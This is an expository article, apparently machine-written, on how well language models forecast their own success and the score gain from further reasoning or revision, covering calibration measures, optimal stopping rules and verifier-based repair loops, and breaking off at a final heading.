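# How well language models predict their own performance and the gain from further effort

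## What it means to forecast one's own gain

A user can ask a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, how likely it is to solve a problem, what score its answer will get, or how much further effort would improve the answer. Most research concerns forecasts of success or of the final score. Far fewer studies measure forecasts of improvement, although these matter most to anyone paying for the extra effort.

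A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop until it submits its work. Suppose an agent has written a patch for a bug, and the patch passes six of the ten tests in the repository. The maintainers will grade it on a larger set of tests that the agent cannot see, and the agent has enough budget left to try again. Whether another try is worthwhile depends on the difference between the expected score if the agent continues and the expected score if it submits now, and on the resources the try would use.

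An *attempt* is one complete try at a task, ending in something a grader can score. *Further effort* is any work the agent does after it has a usable answer or after an attempt has failed, whether more reasoning, a revision or a new attempt. The *stop-now value* is the expected score of what the agent has at this point, and the *continue value* is the expected score if it goes on from the same point under a stated budget. The *forecast gain* is the agent's own estimate of the continue value minus the stop-now value. The *realised gain* is the measured score after further effort minus the measured score without it.

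Unlike a gain forecast, a *success forecast* is the model's stated probability that it will solve or has solved a task. On a pass-or-fail task, a success forecast for the finished patch estimates the stop-now value. A forecast of 70% made before any work has begun is neither of the two values, because it doesn't show how much of the 70% will come from the first draft and how much from later revision.

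Metacognition is the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking. Psychologists who study it distinguish monitoring from control, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to language models. Forecasting a gain is monitoring. Control requires a *stopping rule*, which determines at each checkpoint whether to continue or submit the current result. The theory of optimal stopping covers how to choose such a rule.

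A run that has ended has no continuation to score, so researchers need to produce one to measure the realised gain. They can do this by *forced continuation*, in which they make the model go on from a point where it stopped or could have stopped. To collect forecasts without disturbing a run, they can use *prefix replay*, in which they show a model the first part of a recorded run and ask what it expects from the rest.

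### Replacing the old answer or keeping the best

The gain depends on what happens to the patch already in hand. If the new attempt overwrites it, the gain is signed and can fall below zero. If someone keeps the better of the two, a bad second attempt wastes effort but costs no score, and the relevant quantity is the *positive-part gain*. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GainCtrl*, define it for an agent with visible history *h* and a retained score *r* as

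g(h, r) = E[ max(Y − r, 0) | h ],

where Y is the score that the continuation can reach. Outcomes below *r* count as zero. Their estimate of *g* comes from a small statistical model outside the agent, not from the agent itself, but the definition serves for a self-forecast just as well.

The question "How much would another try help?" can have four defensible answers. Suppose the current patch scores 0.60, and another attempt would score 0.90 with probability 0.4 and 0.30 with probability 0.6. The new attempt would score 0.54 on average, so the expected signed gain is −0.06, and replacing the current patch regardless of the result would be a mistake. Keeping the better of the two patches gains 0.30 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest, so the expected positive-part gain is 0.12. The median result is a loss of 0.30, and the best case is a gain of 0.30.

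Anyone who asks a model to forecast a gain therefore has to specify which forecast they want. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does this unusually carefully in a prompt that has a model predict the result of a proposed experiment. The model must give the median gain of a single run over a stated reference, with the budget and evaluation target fixed in advance, and not an average over repeated runs, a best case or a confidence score.

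Negative gains occur in practice. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports tests of two open-weight models, each with 32 billion parameters, on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The reasoning budget ranged from 500 to 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Each additional 500 tokens helped less as the budget grew, and extra reasoning lowered accuracy beyond about 12,000 tokens.

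Keeping the best result avoids such losses only if there is a way to identify it. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) describes a persistent "verification gap" across ten leading models. The agents did not reliably choose the good results they had generated, so parallel attempts helped less than they could have. The coding agent has the same problem because it cannot run the hidden tests. It can compare two patches on the ten tests it can run, but beyond that it has to guess, so its gain will usually be smaller than the positive-part figure.

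### Scoring forecasts of success

Success forecasts can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely the forecasts match average outcomes. If they are calibrated, 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance succeed. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. In the table, three imaginary forecasters judge the same ten patches, five of which succeed.

| Patches | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
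|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | succeed | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | succeeds | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | fails | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | fail | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mean forecast (true rate 0.50) | | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Calibration error | | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Brier score | | 0.25 | 0.185 | 0.16 |

The calibration error here is the average, over groups of equal forecasts, of the absolute gap between the forecast and the group's share of successes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The Brier score is the mean of (p − c)², where *p* is the forecast and *c* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A lower Brier score is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

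Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in deciding which patch deserves more work. B ranks every case correctly but shows *overconfidence*, meaning that its forecasts are higher on average than the outcomes, here by 0.25. Someone with past records could correct B by reading 0.6 as "almost certainly fails", but no such relabelling would make A useful for choosing between patches. C makes two ordering mistakes and still gets the best Brier score, because its probabilities are close to the actual success rates.

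### Scoring forecasts of gain

A gain is a difference between two scores, so forecasts of it need different measures. The *mean signed error* is the average of forecast gain minus realised gain, and a positive value means that the forecasts overstate the gain on average. The *slope* is that of a line fitted to realised gain against forecast gain. A slope of 1 means that a forecast higher by 0.10 goes with a realised gain higher by 0.10 on average, while a slope near zero means that realised gain barely changes with the forecast. *Rank correlation*, usually Spearman's, runs from −1 to 1 and measures only how closely the order of the cases by forecast gain matches their order by realised gain.

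The measures can disagree sharply. Suppose a model forecasts gains of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 on three groups of tasks, where the true average gains are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The rank correlation is 1, the slope is 0.5 and the mean signed error is +0.10. A user dividing a fixed budget among the groups would benefit from following these forecasts, but a user who continues whenever the forecast gain exceeds the cost would continue too often. A model that forecasts gains of 0, 0.10 and 0.20 where the true gains are 0.20, 0.10 and 0 has a mean signed error of zero, even though it ranks the groups in reverse order.

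Sometimes a model's signal about its own gain can be evaluated only by rank correlation. In *Catch Your Breath* (2025), a model can respond "don't know" to delay its output by one step of computation. The probability of that response is not a forecast in units of accuracy, so it has no signed error, but it can be compared with the improvement from the extra step. The Spearman correlations between the two were 0.383, 0.157 and 0.271 at three successive steps, so the probability did predict the gain, but only weakly.

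The level at which a study computes the correlation also matters. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the early progress curves of autonomous research agents. The models were acting as outside forecasters, not judging their own work. When they read several runs of a task together, their forecasts ranked the tasks by remaining improvement with a Spearman correlation of 0.72. For a single run, they did no better than repeating the last observed value, which is equivalent to forecasting no gain. This zero forecast is a useful baseline for any study of gains, because a forecaster that cannot beat it adds no information beyond the current score.

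A single outcome is a poor test of a single forecast. If the current work on a pass-or-fail task succeeds 40% of the time and a further attempt succeeds 55% of the time, the true gain from replacing one with the other is 0.15. When the two outcomes are independent, one comparison shows a failure becoming a success 33% of the time, no change 49% of the time and a success becoming a failure 18% of the time. The realised gain is therefore +1, 0 or −1, never close to 0.15. Averaging about 200 such comparisons reduces the standard error to 0.05, which is barely enough to distinguish a gain of 0.15 from one of 0.05, so researchers must either rerun the same checkpoint many times or pool forecasts across many tasks. This noise also lowers the rank correlation of even a perfect forecaster, but it leaves the mean signed error and the slope correct on average.

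### Why overconfidence does not settle the matter

It is tempting to reason that a model which overrates its chances must also overrate the benefit of going on. The arithmetic does not support the inference. Write S and C for the true stop-now and continue values, and s and c for the values the model states. The error in the forecast gain is then

(c − s) − (C − S) = (c − C) − (s − S).

The bias in the predicted gain equals the bias in the predicted value of continuing minus the bias in the predicted value of stopping now. This holds for both signed and positive-part gain, provided that the value of continuing accounts for whether the agent keeps its best result.

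Suppose the true values are 0.40 before further effort and 0.55 after it, and the model states 0.70 and 0.75. It overstates both values but understates the gain, forecasting 0.05 when the true gain is 0.15. If another attempt is worthwhile only when it adds more than 0.10 to the score, the model should continue, but it would stop if it relied on its own forecast. If it had stated 0.50 and 0.75, it would have overstated the gain by 0.10. If it had overstated both values by the same amount, its forecast of the gain would have been correct.

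Because a probability cannot exceed 1, a model that gives its current patch a 0.95 chance of being correct cannot forecast a gain above 0.05, whatever the true gain is. Severe overconfidence about finished work therefore limits how much a model can overstate the value of more work. Overconfidence about work not yet done raises the forecast gain, and only measurement can show which effect is stronger in a given model.

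People also err in both directions. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of research on self-assessment, reports that learners who start with little knowledge underestimate how much they can still learn, and that people who start out best at a task tend to forecast the largest improvement, although they have the least room for it. These findings are at most an analogy, because they concern learning over time and not a second try at one problem. But they show that a forecast of improvement can be wrong in ways that a forecast of present ability would not reveal.

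There is a good deal of evidence that agents are overconfident about success, but it does not show whether they overestimate or underestimate their gains from further effort. To find out, a study needs both stated values and both true values at the same checkpoint.

### Origins in forecasts of knowledge

Much of this research goes back to work at the AI company Anthropic. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied two kinds of success forecast. In one of them, P(True), a model answered a question and was then shown its answer and asked whether it was true or false. The forecast was the probability it assigned to "true". These forecasts were reasonably calibrated when the prompt included a few worked examples, but mostly near 50% when it didn't.

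P(IK), for "I know", is a model's forecast, made before it answers, of whether it will answer correctly. The researchers drew 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, counted the correct ones, and trained the model to predict the proportion from the question alone. On new trivia questions, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. On arithmetic, which it had not been trained on, the trivia-trained forecaster was very good at separating problems the model would get right from those it would get wrong (AUROC 0.928), but its Brier score was a mediocre 0.194. Adding arithmetic to its training lowered the Brier score to 0.042, while the AUROC had little room to improve. On another unfamiliar task, completing passages of text, the trivia-trained forecaster was underconfident. It gave uniformly low probabilities and got a Brier score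 of 0.431, worse than answering 50% every time.

When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model put its chance of knowing at 18%. With the relevant encyclopedia article in the prompt, its forecast rose to 78%. This was a sensible response to help, but the rise does not measure how much the help improved the answers. In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether such forecasts depend on the model itself or only on the difficulty of the question. They compared two models of equal size with different training data, on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model showed slight self-knowledge, giving forecasts about six percentage points higher on the questions that it alone got right (0.463 against 0.408 for one, 0.477 against 0.409 for the other).

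### How large real gains can be

On several kinds of task, further effort changes the score too often for zero to be a reliable forecast of the gain, according to measurements by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. After each submission, they invited the model to refine its answer or try something substantially different. In one condition they told it only that the answer had been saved. In the other they told it whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned. This was in effect a forced continuation, and the models made no forecasts.

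The table gives the average gains in percentage points. The budget column compares a typical published token limit with the largest tested, and the submission columns compare the first submission with the best in the run.

| Benchmark | Larger token budget, no feedback | More submissions, no feedback | More submissions, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | +11.4 (1M to 10M) | +5.3 | +7.5 |
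| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +8.3 (64K to 5M) | +9.3 | +25.2 |
| HealthBench (clinical conversations) | +0.1 (16K to 10M) | +12.7 | +15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | +0.3 (16M to 30M) | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 (7.3M to 10M) | +8.4 | +12.4 |

All of these are positive-part gains, because a run kept credit for its best submission even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. This overstates how well an agent performs when working alone. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the runs without feedback by their first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. The scoring rule made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct answer once they had one.

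Some of the figures are uncertain. The FrontierMath sample had only twelve tasks, and the budget gain there varied widely between models. A language model graded the HealthBench answers, and the differences between its marks and those of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24. Such errors cancel when marks are averaged, but taking the highest of several marks favors answers that were graded too generously, so some of the HealthBench gain from repeated submissions probably comes from grading error.

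The gain from further effort depends on how the agent uses its token budget as well as on the budget's size. Splitting a fixed token budget into ten independent runs, and counting a task as solved if any run solved it, raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 0.42 to 0.61. On FrontierMath, the same split added only 0.03, and three of the newer models did worse than with one long run. A forecast of gain is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the agent will use the budget.

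The small gains from larger budgets on the two software benchmarks reflect a high starting point more than a lack of room for improvement. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts its comparison at 1 million tokens, and increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. AISI also estimated time horizons on its suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the horizon of frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14.

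## The mathematics of continuing or stopping

To weigh further effort against its expected gain, someone has to express the effort as a penalty in units of score, such as 0.05 for another attempt at the patch. The basic stopping rule is then to continue while the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The hard part is choosing which gain to use and how to estimate it.

### Looking one step ahead, or further

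Suppose the coding agent has to restructure a module before it can fix the remaining bug. The restructuring does not change the expected score, and the fix then raises it by 0.30. Each step carries a penalty of 0.05. An agent that looks only one step ahead submits, because restructuring alone gains nothing and incurs the penalty. An agent that looks two steps ahead continues, because the gain of 0.30 exceeds the total penalty of 0.10, for a net benefit of 0.20.

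The standard remedy is to work backwards from the last permitted step. Once the module is in order, the fix is worth 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. Before the restructuring, the whole prospect is worth 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, which is more than the zero the agent gets by submitting. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, write this reasoning down for a language model that revises its output up to N times. If *x* is the current score, g(x) is what that score is worth and *c* is the cost of one revision, then the value of being at stage *k* is

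V_k(x) = max{ g(x), −c + E[V_{k+1}(x′)] },

where x′ is the score after the next revision and V_N(x) = g(x). The term g(x) is the value of stopping. The other term is the value of continuing, on the assumption that the agent also makes the best choice at every later stage. The one-step rule replaces V_{k+1} with g and so ignores everything after the next revision.

Sometimes one step is enough. Hammar and colleagues prove that the best policy is a single threshold, the same at every stage, when the following conditions hold:

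- The loop keeps the best output so far.
- Every revision costs the same.
- The payoff is proportional to the score.
- The next score depends only on the current one and on chance. A higher current score never leads to a lower next score, and it leaves less to gain.

Under the last condition, the benefit of continuing shrinks as the score rises, so each stage has a threshold score above which the agent should stop. Having more revisions left cannot reduce the benefit of continuing, so this threshold cannot rise as the deadline approaches. It also cannot fall, because the kept score never drops. An agent that has reached the next stage's threshold would stop after one more revision anyway, so having further revisions available adds nothing. The thresholds are therefore all equal. Only one revision remains at the last stage, so the common threshold is the score at which the expected gain from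 one more revision equals its cost. This makes the one-step rule optimal under these conditions. The restructuring example violates them, because the expected gain jumps from 0 to 0.30 while the score stays the same.

Hammar and colleagues tested the threshold on EffiBench, a set of programming tasks. Code that fails its tests scores zero, and working code scores higher the less time and memory it uses. They first ran three low-cost commercial models for ten revisions on each of 50 tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four revisions, while the cost grew roughly linearly. They then fitted a statistical model of the next score to these runs and used simulations to find the best threshold for each language model at each of four weights on quality. In all twelve combinations of model and weight, the threshold gave a higher payoff, net of cost, on 50 new problems than an earlier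 adaptive rule or any fixed number of revisions from one to six.

The loop measured the true score after every revision, and no language model made any forecasts. The result therefore applies to an agent with a reliable test suite, but not to one that must guess how good its patch is. The condition of diminishing gains is also approximate, because the researchers read it off a fitted average curve and then treated it as exact.

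Gains come less smoothly in long research and engineering runs. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two benchmarks of such work, AutoLab and EdgeBench. Average scores rose in every recorded interval in all ten task categories, but the share of models that improved on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. A late interval may therefore have a positive expected gain even though about half of the models don't improve during it.

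Their stopping rule uses two forecasts, one of the gain over the next interval and one of the gain over the whole remaining budget. If either gain exceeds its cost, the agent continues for one interval and then checks again. In the restructuring example, the agent continues because the gain over the whole budget (0.30) exceeds the cost (0.10). The rule can still make the agent stop too early. If the budget covered seven steps and only the second one helped, running to the end would cost 0.35 for a gain of 0.30, so the agent would submit at once, even though stopping after two steps would have earned a net 0.20.

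Zheng and colleagues replayed the rule on recorded progress curves from 492 individual AutoLab runs and on 252 EdgeBench curves, each of which is an average for one model on one task. The table shows how many points out of 100 each kind of rule lost on average compared with running to the end, over the range of costs that all the rules could reach.

| Stopping rule | AutoLab | EdgeBench |
|---|---|---|
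| Stop at a preset share of the budget | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| Stop after a long enough time without improvement | 19.4 | 3.2 |
| Stop when the last interval's gain is small | 22.9 | 1.9 |
| Stop when the last two intervals' gain is small | 24.3 | 2.0 |
| Forecast the next and the remaining gain | 8.8 | 1.8 |

On AutoLab, stopping when recent gains stalled did worse than ignoring progress. That rule makes the one-step mistake on real runs by treating a flat stretch as a sign that the rest of the run will be flat. On EdgeBench, the recent-gain rules did better than a preset budget, but this is a weaker test because averaged curves hide when individual runs stalled and recovered. With a penalty per unit of budget set in advance using other models' runs, the forecasting rule cut running time by 32.8% on AutoLab with a loss of 1.5 points, and by 30.9% on EdgeBench with a loss of 1.2 points. As in *GainCtrl*,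 a statistical model outside the agent made the forecasts.

### Lowering the forecast after failures

The threshold of Hammar and colleagues depends only on the best score so far, so five revisions in a row that don't improve that score leave the decision unchanged. This is reasonable only if failures give no information about the task, but they usually do, because a hard task produces more failures than an easy one.

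Let *p* be the chance that an attempt at a pass-or-fail task succeeds, and suppose the agent has no idea what *p* is, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. This is a uniform prior. Suppose also that, for a given *p*, the attempts are independent. The probability of *k* failures in a row is then (1 − p)^k, and Bayes' rule weights each possible value of *p* by that probability. The expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is

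∫ p(1 − p)^k dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^k dp = [1 / ((k + 1)(k + 2))] ÷ [1 / (k + 1)] = 1 / (k + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The forecast is 1/2 before any attempt, 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two.

Across a large collection of tasks with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, half of all first attempts succeed. Most of the easy tasks drop out after the first attempt, so the average success rate among the remaining tasks is 1/3, even though no individual task has become harder. An agent that predicts a 50% chance of success before every attempt is calibrated on its first attempts, but after four failures the correct figure is 1/6, so its forecast is three times too high.

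A different prior gives a different rate of decline. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, consider an agent that searches old records for a missing detail, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for an order. The records contain the detail with probability *r*. If they do, each search finds it with probability *a*, and if they don't, every search fails. After *k* failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

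r·a·(1 − a)^k ÷ [1 − r + r(1 − a)^k].

The formula also applies to repeated attempts at a task that may be impossible for the agent. In the table, three hypothetical agents all start with a forecast of 0.5 for the first attempt. The first knows that its success rate is exactly 0.5. The second has a uniform prior over its success rate. The third gives the task a 20% chance of being impossible and otherwise expects each attempt to succeed with probability 0.625.

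| Failures so far | Known rate of 0.5 | Uniform prior | Possibly impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.143 | 0.018 |

If a success adds 1 to an agent's payoff and each attempt subtracts 0.15, the agent with the known rate never gives up, the agent with the uniform prior gives up after five failures, and the agent that allows for impossibility gives up after three. Each agent needs to look only one step ahead, because the chance of success never rises after a failure. Wang and colleagues prove that whenever *r* is below 1, there is a finite number of failures after which another search is no longer worthwhile. Their proof assumes that the system knows *r* and *a* and can recognize a success. In their model, an agent that stops searching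 asks a person shared by several agents, so the best stopping point also depends on how busy that person is.

The assumption of independent attempts can fail in either direction. An agent that learns from an error message may be more likely to succeed on its next attempt, while one that keeps repeating the same approach is less likely to. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-3B, repeatedly revise its answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Revision corrected 41.5% of the wrong answers in the first round and 3.2% in the fifth. Under the uniform prior, the success rate would have fallen much more slowly on average. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model fixed the easily repaired errors first, as would be expected if some of the problems were beyond it.

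### When an agent acts only on its high estimates

Forecasts that are right on average can still be too high every time they lead an agent to continue. Suppose another attempt would add exactly 0.05 at every checkpoint, and the agent's estimate is too high by 0.10 half the time and too low by 0.10 the other half. The estimates are then 0.15 and −0.05, which average to the correct 0.05. If an attempt must add more than 0.08 to be worthwhile, the agent continues only when its estimate is 0.15. The attempt then adds 0.05, so every estimate that leads the agent to continue is 0.10 too high.

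This selection effect also complicates research on gain forecasts. In the example, the mean signed error is zero over all checkpoints but +0.10 over those where the agent chose to continue. A study that scores only the chosen continuations would find overestimation in an unbiased forecaster, which is one reason to use forced continuation.

The agent can correct for this by moving each estimate toward the average gain. If true gains vary between checkpoints with variance s², and the errors are independent of them with variance n², the best linear correction keeps a fraction s² / (s² + n²) of each estimate's distance from the average. This fraction is also the slope of a regression of realised gain on forecast gain. In the example, the true gains do not vary, so the fraction is zero and the agent should use the average, 0.05, at every checkpoint. If gains and errors both had a standard deviation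 of 0.10, the fraction would be one half, and the agent should lower an estimate of 0.15 to 0.10. The agent or its user needs records of past gains from similar work to make this correction.

Disappointment is a poor measure of the harm done. With a cost of 0.08, each mistaken continuation in the example loses 0.03, although the disappointment is 0.10. With a cost of 0.03, the agent should always continue, so its high estimates lead it to the right choice and its low ones make it give up a net benefit of 0.02. Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let *Q* be the true net value of the better of two plans, continuing for one interval or running to the end, and let *ε* be the larger of the errors in the two gain forecasts. An error causes a loss only if it reverses the decision, and the loss at that checkpoint is then at most *ε*, because a reversal requires *Q* to lie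 within *ε* of zero.

The agent can fall short of the best of three fixed plans (stopping at once, continuing for one interval, or running to the end) by at most the expected sum of these losses over the checkpoints it reaches. The proof requires a fixed list of checkpoints, costs that add up, a score that never falls because the agent keeps its best result, and decisions that use only what has happened so far. It also assumes that the option of stopping does not change how the agent works before it stops. An agent might work differently if told that a supervisor may cut it off, and the bound would not cover that case. The bound also does not imply that any forecaster's errors are small.

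### Why a forecast of final correctness is not enough

In many success forecasts, a model partway through its work states how likely its final answer is to be right. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) show in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that even a perfect forecast of this kind is not enough for an agent to decide whether to stop.

Two probabilities can be compared at the same point in a model's reasoning. The *commitment* is the probability that the answer the model would give if it stopped there is correct. The *verdict* is the probability that the answer it will eventually give is correct. On a pass-or-fail task, the commitment is the value of stopping now, and the verdict is the value of continuing for an agent that runs to the end and submits its last answer. Suppose the verdict is 50% on two problems, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right on the first and a 25%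 chance on the second. The agent should stop on the first problem and continue on the second, even though the verdicts are identical.

Tracking a forecast of whether the final answer will be right does not show whether further reasoning helps. An accurate forecast is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of being right if it stops now and a 50% chance if it continues. If it is going to continue, an accurate forecast for the final answer is already 50%, because it includes the expected harm. The forecast will move up and down as the reasoning proceeds, but its expected change is zero whether the extra reasoning helps or hurts. Predictable drift in the forecast is therefore a sign of poor calibration, not of harmful reasoning.

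The commitment, the probability that the current answer is correct, can change as the agent reasons, and the agent needs to know the expected change. Zhou and colleagues track the commitment step by step to the end of the reasoning, where the current answer becomes the final answer and the commitment equals the verdict, the probability that the final answer is correct. The expected total change from now until the end must therefore equal the current verdict minus the current commitment. If this difference is negative, stopping now gives a better answer on average than finishing. If further reasoning carries a penalty, the agent should subtract the expected penalty from the difference, which gives the basic rule again.

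The derivation assumes exact probabilities and a fixed way of continuing. It also compares stopping now only with running to the end, so even when the commitment is above the verdict, the agent might do better still by reasoning a little longer and stopping before further reasoning does harm.

To measure the gap, Zhou and colleagues tested small open-weight reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Every 512 tokens, they copied the reasoning so far, ended it and asked for an answer, without interrupting the original run. For the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), they found 379 points at which the current answer was correct, and they ran four new continuations from each. Accuracy, which started at 100%, fell by 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. The losses came from a few problems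 on which the model repeatedly switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Because every point started with a correct answer, continuing could not have raised accuracy, so the 3.6-point drop does not measure the average effect of further reasoning.

In a further experiment, the researchers separated the probability that the current answer is correct from the probability that the final answer will be. At 90 of these points, they inserted a remark into the reasoning that the model had made an error and that the answer should be a particular wrong value. An answer taken immediately afterwards was correct only 32.2% of the time. When the model continued, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false remark. An agent that tracked only one of these probabilities would see either a large drop or almost no change, but comparing the two shows that it should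 continue.

Zhou and colleagues also offer an explanation for curves in which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Such curves often average only over the problems the model is still working on. If a model has correct current answers to three of four problems and finishes two of those three, accuracy on the remaining two is 50%, down from 75%, although no answer has changed. The researchers separated the effect of problems dropping out from the effect of answers changing by following the same runs from one budget to the next, between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The figures are changes in percentage points.

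| Model and problems | Accuracy among unfinished runs | Change in the answers | Change in which runs remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH-500 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH-500 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |

The answers improved in all three cases, including on OlympiadBench, a harder set of problems. The same was true for the four other models the researchers tried. When they raised the smallest model's limit to 16,384 tokens, it improved by 7.9 points over its result at 4,096, but the interval ran from −4.4 to +21.8. The evidence that further reasoning doesn't make answers worse is therefore weaker at longer budgets. The decline beyond 12,000 tokens in *When More Thinking Hurts* may have the same explanation, depending on whether its averages cover all problems or only the unfinished ones.

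If models rarely replace correct answers with wrong ones, even perfect stopping can add little accuracy. On MATH-500, an oracle that knew the right answers and stopped each run at its best checkpoint raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the smallest model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the one with 7 billion parameters. It also used 39% fewer tokens, so on these problems good stopping mostly saves tokens. None of the practical rules tested, 44 for one model and 21 for the other, improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. The samples were small (110 and 80 runs), and the result covers only mathematics problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters. It may not extend to agents that edit files for hours, since they can do kinds of damage that a model reasoning about one equation cannot.

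### Repair when the checker makes mistakes

An agent that cannot see its true score may ask a verifier, often another call to a language model, whether its current work is correct. If the verifier objects, the agent revises the work and asks again. Both the verifier and the revision can go wrong. VRR-Stop, the stopping method that Wu and colleagues propose for this loop, describes the errors with four probabilities:

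- ρ₀, that the verifier accepts a wrong answer
- ρ₁, that it rejects a correct one
- α, that a revision turns a wrong answer into a correct one
- β, that a revision turns a correct answer into a wrong one

If *b* is the current probability that the answer is correct, the expected gain from one more revision is

G = (1 − b)α − bβ.

The gain is positive when *b* is below α / (α + β) and negative above it. The verifier's votes are used only to estimate *b* and do not affect this boundary. In an ordinary loop with Qwen2.5-3B, α was 0.423 and β was 0.020, so a revision was worthwhile when *b* was below about 0.95. In a stress test with the same model, α was 0.320 and β was 0.786, which lowered the boundary to 0.29. At *b* = 0.70, a revision gains 0.11 in the ordinary loop and loses 0.45 in the stress test. A fixed rule such as "revise unless 90% sure" would therefore work well in the ordinary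 loop, but in the stress test it would call for harmful revisions whenever *b* was between 0.29 and 0.90.

To estimate *b*, VRR-Stop collects eight votes from the verifier and applies Bayes' rule. With the stress test's error rates (ρ₀ = 0.364 and ρ₁ = 0.177) and a starting probability of 0.70, five acceptances out of eight give *b* = 0.75 and four give *b* = 0.27, so a single vote can move the estimate across the boundary.

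The share of votes that accept is a tempting substitute for correctness, but it can mislead. If *V* is the share of answers that are truly correct, the average acceptance rate is

A = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)V.

Wu and colleagues warn that acceptance can rise while true validity falls. If the verifier is better than chance and its error rates are fixed, *A* and *V* move in the same direction under the formula. For such a verifier, they can diverge only if the error rates change, for example because later wrong answers are more convincing than earlier ones. If validity falls from 0.70 to 0.50 while ρ₀ rises from 0.36 to 0.80 and ρ₁ stays at 0.18, acceptance rises from 0.68 to 0.81. This divergence violates the assumption of stable error rates behind VRR-Stop's estimates.

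In individual cases, acceptance can differ from validity by chance. In one stress-test problem about a charge for every 10 minutes of use, the model's original answer of 75 dollars was correct but got only four of the eight votes. The revised answer of 40 dollars was wrong but got six.

That revision went wrong because the researchers had altered the reviser's copy of the problem to read "17 minutes". They corrupted the reviser's copies throughout the stress test, which was designed so that revision would often do damage. Five compulsory rounds of revision cut the share of correct answers from 0.700 to 0.116, while VRR-Stop finished at 0.722, which gives the headline improvement of 60.6 percentage points. Never revising would have done nearly as well, since VRR-Stop beat that policy by only 2.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to +4.8. In the ordinary loop, without the corruption, five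 compulsory rounds reached 0.875 and VRR-Stop only 0.845.

Results with other models fit the bound of Zheng and colleagues, which implies that an estimation error matters only when it reverses a decision. For a verifier based on Mistral-7B, the estimate of ρ₀ was wrong by 0.66, yet the final share of correct answers was 0.463, compared with 0.467 using the true error rates. For a verifier based on Llama-3-8B, the estimate of ρ₁ was 0.077 when the true value was 0.609. The formula therefore counted each rejection as strong evidence of a mistake, and the loop kept revising answers that it should have left alone. The final share of correct answers was 0.223, compared with 0.803 using the true error rates. Collecting more votes from this verifier could not correct the estimate, because it accepted correct answers hardly more often than wrong ones. A cautious fallback, which replaced an answer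 only if the new one won at least five more votes out of eight, reached 0.793.

VRR-Stop assumes that votes are independent given the truth, that error rates are stable across rounds, and that answers are either right or wrong. The correction rate fell from 41.5% to 3.2%, which violates the stability assumption. The method also evaluates only the next revision, so it would miss a repair that takes two rounds.

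## Forecasts of the chance of success

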